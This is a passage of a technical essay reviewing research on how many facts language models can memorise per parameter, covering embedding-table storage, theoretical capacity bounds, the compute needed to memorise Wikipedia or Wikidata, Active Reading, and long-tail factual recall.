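*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the 3.6 bits as a refinement of the earlier figure and combines the two into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. But the two experiments measured different things. In a random sequence, every token is information, and the model only has to continue the sequence. A model that learns biographies also has to learn English sentences and attach each value to a name in a way that works when the wording changes. Allen-Zhu and Li did not count the wording as stored information. So 2 bits seems the better guide for facts in prose, and 3.6 bits is closer to the raw storage available. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Wikidata would need about 6 billion parameters instead of 11 billion.

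### A model whose width grows with the logarithm of the number of facts

*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, October 2026) reports that capacity grows exponentially with the width of the model, which appears to contradict all of the above. The paper suggests that language models may be able to hold substantially more knowledge than earlier experiments indicated.

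A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The embeddings form a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the length of a row is the model's width. We call the remaining parameters, in the attention and feed-forward layers, the body of the model.

Basareh and colleagues trained very small, single-layer models on random triples. Each entity and relation had its own token, so a fact consisted of three tokens, and the model had to produce the third when given the first two. Each list of facts used three relations and between 15 and 16,640 entities, giving 45 to 49,920 facts. A model counted as memorising a list only if it got every fact right. They allowed up to 40,000 exposures to each fact, 40 times as many as Allen-Zhu and Li. For each list, they searched for the best training settings and the narrowest model that succeeded.

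The required width rose only from about 3 to 19 as the number of facts grew more than a thousandfold, from 45 to 49,920. Over this range, a logarithmic curve with an offset fitted the results well, and a statistical test rejected the alternatives the researchers tried, including a straight line and a power law.

The widest of these models had only 4,617 parameters in its body. Its 49,920 facts contained about 14 bits each, or 700,000 bits in total, which is 152 bits for every parameter in the body. The body can't have stored the facts, because training used 16-bit arithmetic, and even a 32-bit number can't hold 152 bits.

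Most of the facts were in the embedding table, which the headline result does not count. With 16,640 entities, three relations and a width of 19, the table had about 316,000 parameters, or 99% of the total, compared with 25% for the smallest list. Basareh and colleagues report these numbers themselves. When they counted every parameter, the models held between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter on all the lists with 1,560 facts or more, and the figure had stopped rising. This is almost exactly what Allen-Zhu and Li found, despite the much longer training.

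The counting bound also explains the logarithm. In the largest experiment, each entity was the subject of three facts of 14 bits each, so its row in the table had to hold 42 bits, and 19 numbers at 2.2 bits each hold about that much. With more entities, each fact has more possible values, so the number of bits per fact rises with the logarithm of the number of entities, and each row has to be slightly longer. But the table also has to have a row for every entity, and the model is large because there are so many rows.

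This helps little with an encyclopaedia. If the trend continued up to 1.65 billion facts about 550 million entities, the width would be about 48 and the body would have fewer than 30,000 parameters, but the table would have about 27 billion. That is somewhat more than the last row of the earlier table gives for the same number of facts, because here each fact has even more possible values. This extrapolation is only an illustration, since it goes more than 30,000 times beyond the range of the experiment.

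Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, had already worked out how a model can store facts this way. They prove that a small transformer can answer correctly if each subject's embedding contains the answers to all the questions about that subject, placed side by side. The body then only has to pick out the answer that matches the relation in the question. To test whether trained models do something similar, they froze the feed-forward layers of a trained model and gave the subjects new embeddings for a different set of facts. The model answered correctly. They describe the total number of parameters as "similar" to that of a model that stores the facts in its body.

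Commercial models can't use the embedding table like this for an encyclopaedia. They have a fixed vocabulary (GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens) and build most names from several tokens, so an obscure mayor has no row of her own. Basareh and colleagues also tested what happens when rows are scarce. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but went from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations, which left the table with 48 times fewer rows. The required width rose from 6 to 45, and most of the parameters were now in the body instead of the table. The facts still took up roughly as much room as before. By the paper's formulas for model size, the model stored about 2.2 bits per parameter in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

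### What better training can change

Basareh and colleagues' more useful finding is that poor training can easily look like a lack of capacity. When they tuned only the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and the batch size (the number of examples per adjustment), the models needed to be much wider, and storing ten times as many facts required about 30 times as many parameters in the body. They argue that earlier researchers, including Lu and colleagues, tuned and trained their models too little to see how much the models could hold.

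Tuning also affected whether the models could save room on facts that follow from others. In one dataset, every relation worked in both directions, as with siblings. In another, one relation combined the other two, as "grandmother" combines "mother" and "parent". After thorough tuning, the models needed less width for these facts than for the same number of unrelated ones, but after limited tuning they needed just as much. Longer or better training might also have produced a saving on the company longitudes that Lu and colleagues tested.

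However, Basareh and colleagues found that the number of training exposures needed for perfect recall rises steeply as the model's width approaches its minimum. A developer with plenty of parameters can teach the same facts with much less repetition, so it makes sense to use a model well above the minimum size.

Making a model deeper is another way to add parameters. At a fixed width of 8, models with one layer could memorise 730 facts and models with 16 layers could memorise 4,850. Capacity grew less than proportionally to the number of layers, but the deeper models might have done better with more training, since many were still converging late in the time allowed. All of the models in this experiment held roughly 2 bits per parameter when the embedding table is included in the parameter count.

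### Why theoretical bounds disagree

Some mathematical results seem to imply a capacity far above 2 bits per parameter. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves that a transformer can memorise the labels for N sequences with about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1.65 billion facts, √N is about 41,000.

The counting bound still applies, so if the facts contain 22 billion bits, the 41,000 parameters would need to hold more than 500,000 bits each. Kajitsuka and Sato state that the total storage is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits in each. Their theorem shows how few parameters are enough when each can be extremely long, so it doesn't help a developer who uses 16-bit numbers. It also assumes that the embeddings of different tokens are at least a minimum distance apart. Without such an assumption, an earlier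 result shows that at least (N − 1)/2 parameters are needed.

Other theorems give much larger parameter counts because they apply to a harder task. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) shows that the number of parameters in a one-layer transformer has to grow with the number of contexts multiplied by the vocabulary size. For the largest list in Basareh and colleagues' experiment, this product is about 830 million, whereas the model had 321,000 parameters. The theorem requires the model to reproduce a whole probability distribution over the next token in every context, while the experiment required only one correct answer.

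Using facts in combination can also take more room than recalling them separately. Ravfogel and colleagues studied questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" A model that must answer immediately needs either a body that grows in proportion to the number of facts or embeddings that grow exponentially with the number of steps in the question. If the model can write down the intermediate answers, it needs little more room than for single facts. This fits the finding that GPT-4 could use facts in reasoning once it had written them out.

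### How far the first premise goes

A model's capacity is finite, so step 1 of the argument is correct, but the limit is probably too high to matter for a fixed snapshot. At 2 bits per parameter, the larger Llama 3 model, with 70 billion parameters, could hold 140 billion bits. That is 28 times the rough estimate of 5 billion bits for English Wikipedia and about six times the 22 billion bits for Wikidata.

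These margins are somewhat optimistic, because a commercial model also needs parameters for grammar, other languages, computer code and its other abilities, and none of these experiments measured how many. The experiments also used models with at most a few billion parameters, so the figure of 2 bits per parameter is an extrapolation for anything larger. However, capacity per parameter would have to be many times lower in large models before Wikipedia stopped fitting, and researchers have seen no sign of such a fall in the sizes they have tested.

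The same 70-billion-parameter model would store only about 3.5 billion bits under the worst of the junk conditions, which is less than the estimate for Wikipedia. It would still have enough capacity, but 100 exposures to each fact amid that much junk would not be enough to use it. For a snapshot, too little repetition of each fact is therefore likely to limit memorisation well before the number of parameters does.

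It is less clear whether a model could memorise every fact on record. A model with 1,000 billion parameters could hold about 150 billion facts at 13.3 bits each, enough for some 700 tables the size of the company table that Lu and colleagues used. The world's records may well contain more facts than that, but without a figure for the total, the counting bound can't show whether they would fit.

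## How much training each fact takes, from a short list to all of Wikipedia

Each repetition of a fact in training takes compute, and a larger model needs more compute per repetition. Lu and colleagues measured how much repetition real facts need, and used the results to estimate that memorising Wikidata would take 1,000 billion parameters and 100 epochs. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent attempt at Meta to teach a fairly small model all of Wikipedia, which we can compare with that estimate.

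### Memorising a company register

Lu and colleagues made a separate training example from each cell of their company table. Each example paired an unfinished sentence with its correct ending, such as the name of a given company's legal representative. They tested the models on the same sentences and counted a fact as memorised only if the whole ending was correct. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could be trained on and still memorise about 95% of them.

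This is easier than answering users' questions, because the wording is never new to the model. In a side experiment, Lu and colleagues used up to 32 wordings for each fact, and for some types of fact a small model's success rate fell to three-quarters of what it had been with a single wording. So their main results probably understate how much training a model needs to answer questions about a fact in users' own words.

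The models in the capacity experiments had between 30 million and 500 million parameters. Capacity rose linearly with the number of non-embedding parameters. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million non-embedding parameters also predicted the capacity of the largest model, which had 308 million. In one run, the largest model memorised all 4.3 million company facts, or one fact for every 72 non-embedding parameters.

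Each fact appeared once per epoch, so an epoch and an exposure are the same thing in these experiments. For a model of fixed size, the results followed the formula

C = C* − α × exp(−β × epochs)

where C is the capacity after a given number of epochs, C* is the ceiling that it approaches, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With every additional epoch, the gap between C and C* shrinks by the same proportion, so early epochs add much more capacity than late ones. Capacity rose from almost nothing at about 35 epochs to near the ceiling at about 1,000. To check that the ceiling was real, the researchers gave a model 10% more facts than C*. It still could not memorise them accurately after 3,000 epochs.

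The formula implies that a smaller model can store the same facts if it is trained for longer. Suppose that capacity is zero at 35 epochs and reaches 99% of the ceiling at 1,000. Then 100 epochs give about 27% of the ceiling. Training for 1,000 epochs instead would allow a model about a quarter of the size to store the same facts, but would take 2.7 times as much computation. On these assumptions, training for around 150 epochs needs the least computation, so the 100 epochs in the Wikidata estimate are a sensible choice for a developer trying to save money.

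The order of training also matters. Lu and colleagues trained a small model on 200,000 facts of one kind and then on 200,000 of another. After training on who wrote which book, the model got 76.1% of the authors right. After further training on the longitudes of companies, it got none right. In the opposite order, it lost all the longitudes and then learned only 13.1% of the authors, far fewer than it could learn from scratch. A developer therefore can't train a model on an encyclopaedia one volume at a time, and has to keep the earlier volumes in the training text until the end.

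Like the gaps between companies' longitudes, the reverse of a fact took up room of its own even though it could be derived. The researchers trained a model both to give a company's registration number from its name and to give the name from the number. It memorised less than half the share that it had when trained on one direction alone, and did no better than a model trained on the two directions for different companies. Training on both facts improved the results only for pairs like a company's type and the numerical code for that type. The model gives both of these from the company's name, and the code adds almost no information to the type.

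Lu and colleagues also mixed the facts with exercises in general skills, such as judging whether a product review is favourable. The model then memorised fewer facts, and its accuracy on the exercises fell slightly. This is small-scale evidence that a commercial model's other abilities leave it less room for facts.

### Does the Wikidata estimate hold up?

For Wikidata, Lu and colleagues fixed the training at 100 epochs and again found that the number of parameters needed grows linearly with the number of facts, at about 67 parameters per fact. Both the estimate of 1,000 billion parameters and the corrected figure of 110 billion come from extrapolating this relationship.

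The line is extrapolated a long way. A model with 1,000 billion parameters is about 3,200 times the size of the largest one the researchers trained, but they checked the line only over a factor of eight. The number of epochs is even less certain, because they chose 100 without evidence about how many a very large model would need.

There is some reason to think it would need fewer. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 ones and zeros, some of which appeared far more often than others. Capacity rose in proportion to the number of parameters, as in Lu and colleagues' work, and larger models also needed fewer presentations of each sequence before they could predict 90% of it correctly. All the models memorised faster as training went on. When the researchers replaced the whole set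 with new random sequences, accuracy fell to chance and then recovered much more quickly than it had risen the first time. After the switch, a one-layer model with 57 million parameters learned some of the new sequences from a single presentation.

The sequences had no patterns to learn, so the models had apparently become better at memorising in general. A model with a trillion parameters and trillions of tokens of earlier training might therefore need far fewer than 100 exposures. But continuing a string of ones and zeros is very different from answering a question about a mayor, and the models forgot the old sequences after the switch, much as happened with the book authors in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

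Lu and colleagues' training method may also have inflated the number. Basareh and colleagues found that training on randomly chosen batches of facts caused sudden jumps in the error, which took many further batches to repair. They avoided the jumps by putting every fact in every batch. That is impossible for a domain the size of Wikidata, but their result suggests that some of the repetition in ordinary training repairs damage done by earlier batches.

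When Lu and colleagues published their estimate in 2024, a model with 1,000 billion parameters sounded extravagant. Companies have since released open models of about that size, such as Mistral AI's Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. A company could therefore build a model as large as even the uncorrected estimate requires, and the corrected estimate requires one only slightly larger than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The remaining obstacle is the cost of the training.

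### Keeping errors low

A model that has memorised 95% of a list still gives one wrong answer in twenty, and reducing that further takes a lot of compute. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) studied how large a model has to be before it rarely gets facts from its training data wrong. They trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters on facts from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of subject, relation and value triples. Each triple appeared once per epoch. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched none of the values that the training data gave for that subject and relation.

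Even on the smallest dataset, which had about 6.5 million facts, the largest model still got about 5% of its training facts wrong after the longest training. It had about 250 parameters per fact, though about 7 would be enough if each parameter stored 2 bits. At 250 parameters per fact, a model would need about 400 billion parameters to cover Wikidata. When the 5% was measured, the model sometimes picked less probable words, as chatbots often do. When it always picked the most probable word, its error rate fell to about 1.5%, but it gave fewer of the correct answers to questions that have several, such as who wrote a paper.

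To get errors down to 5%, the researchers needed a model about ten times the size that a standard rule recommends for the amount of training text, and so about ten times the computation. Each size of model also needed at least 20 epochs to come close to its lowest error rate. The standard rule comes from ordinary text, where the same fact recurs in many places and much of what a model learns about one sentence helps it with the next. Neither was true of the triples. Giving a model of fixed size ten times as many facts for the same number of epochs made it worse, whereas more data normally makes a model better when the data is ordinary text.

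Every model was wrong at least half the time on facts it had never seen, and this error rate started to rise again after many epochs of training. Hron and colleagues also trained separate programs to detect the wrong answers. The larger the model, the harder its few remaining errors were to detect. A developer therefore can't count on easily catching the last few per cent of errors after training.

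### Leaving some facts out

A developer with a limited budget may do better by not trying to teach a model every fact. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, found that when training text contains more facts than a model can hold, it ends up with fewer correct facts than it has room for. The shortfall is greater when some facts appear much more often than others, as they do in almost all real text.

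*Cram Less to Fit More* proposes using the model's error on each piece of training text to find and remove facts that the model is failing to learn. The method also gives more weight to rare facts that the model can learn. On invented facts, this brought the models up to their capacity limit. On Wikipedia text, a version of GPT-2 with 110 million parameters memorised 1.3 times as many facts as it did with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full text. The paper reports that the smaller model's general language ability did not suffer.

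The comparison also shows that standard training used the larger model poorly. It had more than ten times as many parameters but learned only about 30% more facts, whereas in Lu and colleagues' experiments the number would have grown more than tenfold. The difference is probably due to repetition. Lu and colleagues repeated every fact equally, at least 50 times, so the models' size became the limit. Ordinary text repeats a few facts constantly and most facts hardly at all, and a larger model can't store many more of the facts that rarely appear in its training text.

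Results from Basareh and colleagues support this explanation. They also found that a list in which some facts were far more frequent than others needed a model about as wide as the one needed for a list of equally frequent facts. But even the rarest facts appeared in every batch, up to 40,000 times in all. Uneven frequency seems to do little harm if the rarest facts appear often enough.

Dropping facts doesn't help a model cover a whole domain, because the model learns some facts in place of others. But this tradeoff suggests that a developer who needs only part of a domain should choose that part before training.

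### Active Reading on a small part of Wikipedia

Lin and colleagues developed Active Reading as a better way to repeat facts than showing a model the same article again and again. A language model reads an article and suggests ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline, linking a new fact to a familiar one or making up a quiz. It then applies each suggestion to the article and writes out the result, and the researchers train the model on this material. In one version, they tell the model only to learn the article, and in the other they tell it to prepare for the type of test it will face, such as a trivia competition.

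For the first experiment, the researchers used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI designed to be hard for language models. They selected the 3,449 questions that have a Wikipedia article among their sources and used those articles, roughly 6,000 or about 0.1% of Wikipedia, as the basis for the training text. They generated about 4 billion words from the articles, more than half a million for each, and trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on them. They did the same with the filings of listed companies, using questions from FinanceBench. The table gives the share of closed-book questions the model answered correctly after each kind of training. The last row is not closed-book and shows the original model's score when it was given the source document.

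| Training text | Wikipedia questions | FinanceBench questions that ask for a stated fact |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7% | 4% |
| The documents themselves, repeated | 16% | 18% |
| Paraphrases of the documents | 26% | 44% |
| Questions and answers about them | 48% | 44% |
| Active Reading, general instructions | 63% | 66% |
| Active Reading, preparing for a test | 66% | 61% |
| No training, but the document supplied | 66% | 85% |

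Repeating the articles produced very little of the rise from 7% to 66%. Paraphrasing stopped helping early, probably because there are only so many ways to reword an article. With Active Reading, the score was still rising at 4 billion words.

Lin and colleagues checked whether Active Reading had put more of the answers into the training text. In a sample of 100 questions, the plain question-and-answer text contained slightly more of the answers than the Active Reading text did, yet models learned less from it. The main difference was that the Active Reading texts about an article were more varied, repeating one another's phrases much less. This agrees with the biography experiments, where variety also mattered more than repetition.

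The 66% is slightly inflated because the researchers scored the model every 2,000 steps and reported the best result. They also trained only on articles they knew contained the answers. Still, the original model had failed on 93% of the questions even though it had almost certainly seen these Wikipedia articles several times. More varied repetition of the same facts fixed most of those failures.

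### Adding more articles

When Lin and colleagues applied the same treatment to 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, the score on the original questions dropped substantially, although even the larger set was under 2% of Wikipedia. Limited capacity can't explain the drop. By the rough estimate of one bit per word, 2% of Wikipedia contains about 100 million bits, and a model with 8 billion parameters should hold 16 billion. If the number of training steps stayed the same, each original article received only a quarter or a sixteenth as much training, which may account for much of the drop.

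They first raised the learning rate thirtyfold, to a level typical of pre-training, because they suspected that small adjustments were not making enough room for new facts. This damaged what the model already knew, so they mixed in more general text to repair it. They kept the original articles at 5,000 steps and added more and more steps on other text, split equally between other Wikipedia articles and general text. Scores were poor at first. When asked who won a particular award in 2010, one intermediate model named Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in another year and is named in the same article. With the largest amount of other text, the model recovered its original score, but training then took 200,000 steps, 40 times as many as the run it was compared with.

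Lin and colleagues were surprised by the recovery. They credit the general text but don't claim to know the cause. The amount of other Wikipedia material and the total length of training increased along with the general text, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the three. It also doesn't show that the model learned the other articles equally well. The original articles were 0.1% of Wikipedia but received about 5% of the training on Wikipedia material, roughly 50 times their share.

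### All of Wikipedia

For the full attempt, Lin and colleagues generated a trillion tokens of study material from 6 million articles. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on it for four epochs, along with an equal amount of general text, for a total of 8 trillion tokens. This time they gave no articles extra weight. They called the resulting model WikiExpert.

WikiExpert answered 23.5% of SimpleQA correctly, compared with 7.3% for the original model, 17.1% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama and 24.9% for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The gains were small on two sets of more ordinary questions. WikiExpert improved from 29.0% to 31.2% on Natural Questions and from 64.3% to 68.5% on the trivia set TriviaQA, where the same Llama scored 41.5% and 82.7% respectively. WikiExpert became worse at mathematics (from 54.4% to 48.6% on a set of school problems) and programming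 (from 48.0% to 39.4%), while most other abilities changed little.

The two headline results, 66% and 23.5%, aren't directly comparable because they come from different question sets. The 66% is for questions with a Wikipedia source, and the 23.5% is for all of SimpleQA, including questions that Wikipedia may not answer. But the difference in questions can't explain the whole gap. The Wikipedia subset is about 80% of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, so even if all of WikiExpert's correct answers fell within the subset, it would have answered only about 29% of the subset correctly.

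WikiExpert also had less training on each article than the model in the small experiment. Per article, it had about a fifth as much distinct study material and trained on well under half as much text in total. But its study material was still about 170 times as long as the articles, and it trained on that material four times. If the material covered every fact evenly, each fact had about 700 exposures. Even at the 1 bit per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached after 100 exposures, WikiExpert could have stored 8 billion bits, more than the rough estimate of 5 billion for English Wikipedia.

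WikiExpert did considerably worse than we would expect from the experiments with invented biographies. Part of the explanation must be that SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard, so a model that fails most of them may still have stored a good part of Wikipedia. The study material also probably covered facts unevenly, with an article's main points appearing in almost every exercise and a minor date in very few. Wikipedia may contain more arbitrary information than the estimate allows for, and the model was also storing everything it had learned before. No published experiment shows how much each of these factors contributed.

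### The bill, and what a thousand times more would buy

A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. For WikiExpert this gives 6 × 8 billion parameters × 8 trillion tokens, or about 4 × 10²³ operations, in addition to the original training of Llama. Writing the study material with a model of the same size would have added roughly 4%, plus the computation needed to read the articles. In the small experiment, material written by a model nine times as large produced slightly worse results, so there is no sign that a developer needs a larger model to write the material.

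The largest commercial training runs are much bigger. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, one of the highest estimates published that year, and newer models may well have taken more. WikiExpert took less than a thousandth of that. The table compares WikiExpert with other cases. The two Wikidata rows assume 25 tokens for each appearance of a fact, and the capitals row assumes 1,000 exposures in ten-word sentences.

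| What the model is trained on | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 capitals | 8 billion | 2.6 million | 10¹⁷ |
| 0.1% of Wikipedia, first experiment | 8 billion | 10 billion | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| 0.1% of Wikipedia, with 40 times the steps | 8 billion | 840 billion | 4 × 10²² |
| All of Wikipedia (WikiExpert) | 8 billion | 8 trillion | 4 × 10²³ |
| Wikidata, 1.65 billion statements | 110 billion | 4 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ |
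| Wikidata, 15 billion triples | 1,000 billion | 38 trillion | 2 × 10²⁶ |

Even Lu and colleagues' uncorrected estimate is below the figure for Grok 4, and the corrected estimate is less than a hundredth of that figure. Training on every statement in both directions would double the facts and the parameters, and so quadruple the compute, to about 10²⁵. A mixture-of-experts model would need less, since it uses only some of its parameters for each token. These estimates depend on a line that nobody has tested at this size, and they cover only 95% accuracy on questions in a fixed wording. But if step 3 of the argument means that no existing budget would be enough for the training, it is probably false for Wikidata and almost certainly false for Wikipedia.

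It is harder to say whether spending the money would produce accurate answers. A thousand times WikiExpert's training compute is about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Giving every Wikipedia article as much training as the original articles received in the 200,000-step experiment, again with an equal amount of general text, would take about 42 trillion tokens. That would require about five times WikiExpert's compute with an 8-billion-parameter model and about 45 times with a 70-billion-parameter model, so a thousand times WikiExpert's compute would be enough to train the larger model this way about 20 times. The model might then do about as well on all of Wikipedia as the small model did on 0.1% of it, which was 66%. It might do better, because a larger model has more room, or worse, because the recovery might not hold when every article gets the same treatment, which nobody has tested.

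Nobody has shown how to close the rest of the gap either. Some of it may be impossible to close, because even a 70-billion-parameter Llama given the right article produced the answer the graders expected for only 91% of the questions. Lin and colleagues leave open what it would take to reach 100% recall. They cite a suggestion by Lu and colleagues that this is infeasible, but describe the capacity of language models as an open area of research.

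The training compute needed rises roughly with the square of the number of facts, so a thousand times as much compute covers only about 32 times as many facts. At the rate Lu and colleagues measured, 4 × 10²⁶ operations would be enough to memorise about 20 billion facts, 12 times the number of statements in Wikidata. Fewer than a hundred tables the size of their company register would contain that many.

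## Rare, new and unrecorded facts: how much of a domain a model covers

A thousand times as much compute gives a model only about 32 times as many facts. How much that matters to users depends on which facts the model still lacks, because people ask about some facts far more often than others.

### Covering facts and covering questions

A model's coverage of a domain can mean the share of the facts it gets right or the share of people's questions it answers correctly. The two can differ because people ask about some facts, such as the capital of France, far more often than others, such as an obscure mayor's birthday.

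The long tail is the very large number of facts that each appear rarely in text and that people rarely ask about. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) include in the long tail little-known people and places, specialist knowledge, languages with little text online, and history that few websites discuss. They note that researchers have no agreed definition of the term.

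Suppose that a domain has 100 million facts, ranked by popularity, and that people ask about each one in proportion to 1/rank. The second most popular fact then gets half as many questions as the first, and the thousandth gets a thousandth as many. A model that has learned only the n most popular facts can answer this share of the questions:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100,000,000)

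The sum on the right is about 19.0. If the model knows only the most popular 1% of facts, n is a million and the sum on the left is about 14.4, so the model can answer about 76% of the questions. If it knows only the top 10,000 facts, or 0.01% of the total, the sum on the left is about 9.8 and the model can still answer about 52% of the questions.

The result depends heavily on how quickly popularity falls with rank. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the frequency of topics in scholarly literature falls roughly in proportion to 1/rank^1.23. Questions put to a chatbot could follow a steeper or flatter curve. The table shows the share of questions that the most popular facts would answer under three curves.

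| Questions about each fact in proportion to | Top 10,000 facts | Top 1 million | Top 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/rank^0.8 | 14% | 38% | 62% |
| 1/rank | 52% | 76% | 88% |
| 1/rank^1.23 | 91% | 98% | 99% |

A model with high average accuracy can still serve some people poorly. A local historian, for example, might ask almost only about rare facts. According to Badhe and colleagues, models can accurately rank American holidays by popularity but do much worse on events in regions with less online coverage, such as Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia.

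A fact can also be rare in text even though people often ask about it. Many people might want to know a local shop's opening hours, which may appear on only one web page. Models learn from text, so they can miss facts like this.

### Recall on well-known and obscure topics

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a question was strongly correlated with the number of training documents that mention the question's subject. They also found that accuracy on rare facts rose with the logarithm of model size. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, this relationship explained 98% of the variation in accuracy within BLOOM, a family of open models.

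Smith and colleagues combined topic frequency and model size in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Software then compared each reference's title, authors, year and other details with public databases. Each answer received a quality score between 0 and 1, which also depended on whether the reference was relevant. Smith co-founded the checking service, but the other researchers tested its reliability. In that test, the service never passed a reference that human reviewers had judged to be fake.

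For 16 models with known sizes between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀P + 0.46 × log₁₀S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model with 70 billion parameters gets a predicted score of 0.25 on a topic with 1,000 works and 0.57 on a topic with a million. A model ten times as large gets 0.60 on the smaller topic. Making the model ten times as large therefore helps as much as choosing a topic with about 1,600 times as many works.

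The formula explains 60% of the variation in the scores. Size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 points. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in training, since models of the same size differed by up to 0.23. The number of publications is also only a stand-in for a topic's frequency in training text, because Smith and colleagues could not check that frequency.

Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. Among the references that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got right, the median paper had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. A smaller Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same 1971 book listed with different publication years.

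The scores are weak evidence of how much of a literature a model has stored, because each model chose its own ten references. Ten correct references would cover a tiny fraction of the 1.2 million works on climate change, but nearly a third of those on rural school dropout. The low scores on obscure topics may therefore partly reflect a harder task, since the model has few well-known works to choose from.

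DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size (1.6 trillion parameters), scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on both, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far larger than the model sizes used to fit the formula, so they are best read as meaning many times larger than today's models.

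### Seven tiers of obscurity

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests arbitrary facts directly, with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask what year a university, museum or bridge opened. Others ask for a computer scientist's field of research and one related paper, system or colleague. In the hardest tier, some of these scientists have only 10 to 50 citations.

In his paper, Bojie Li sorted the questions into tiers using six models of increasing size. For example, a question belongs in the fourth tier if a model with 235 billion parameters answers it correctly but a model with 32 billion does not. He discarded questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. After a further check for ambiguous names, 1,311 questions remained.

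Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. This relationship explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding.

The design of the test accounts for much of this regularity. Each tier is worth a seventh of the score, or 14.3 points. The five sorting models with known sizes run from 0.5 to 1,000 billion parameters, so each is on average about 6.7 times the size of the one before. If each one answers one more tier than the last, accuracy rises by about 17 points for each tenfold increase in size, close to the measured 15.9. We can therefore infer little from the slope about how many obscure facts exist. Models from 19 developers fell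 near the same line, which is more informative because it suggests that different models tend to learn and miss similar facts. Ten open models also showed a strong logarithmic relationship between size and accuracy on SimpleQA, whose questions nobody had sorted this way.

Bojie Li also examined whether models of a fixed size have become better at recalling obscure facts over time, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The estimated gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so it was not distinguishable from zero. By contrast, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that depends more on reasoning.

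Bojie Li's result doesn't rule out a small improvement. At the upper end of the interval, models would gain 4 points a year, about as much as from being 1.8 times as large. Nor does the result show that better training can't help, since Lin and colleagues' WikiExpert more than tripled its SimpleQA score with no increase in size. The result describes what developers have done with models of a given size, and few developers have tried to fill those models with obscure facts.

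Bojie Li's main purpose was to estimate the size of commercial models from what they know, but the estimates are imprecise. The 90% interval runs from less than a third of the estimate to more than three times it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The test also makes cautious models look smaller than they are. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, compared with 73.5% for the earlier Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the drop mostly to the newer model declining to answer more often.

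Even a famous subject has many facts that few texts mention. For subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, the models gave the right name in 73% of cases but the right founding or opening year in only 47%. For subjects with articles in five editions or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. Many texts name a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened. A developer therefore can't fill the gaps in a model's knowledge of an encyclopaedia just by training it on the articles about obscure subjects.

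### What each further step costs

Under a logarithmic law, every tenfold increase in model size adds the same number of percentage points. The 1/rank example shows how this can happen even though capacity rises in proportion to parameters. If a model learns the most popular facts first, going from 10,000 facts to 100,000 raises the share of questions it can answer from 52% to 64%. Further tenfold increases raise it to 76%, 88% and 100%. Each step adds about 12 points, but the first takes 90,000 new facts and the last takes 90 million.

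The table uses the slope from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* to estimate what a developer would need to raise a model's score on that test. The estimates are again based on the assumption that the compute needed rises with the square of the model's size.

| Points to add | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 times | 1.3 times |
| 5 | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
| 10 | 4.3 times | 18 times |
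| 15.9 | 10 times | 100 times |

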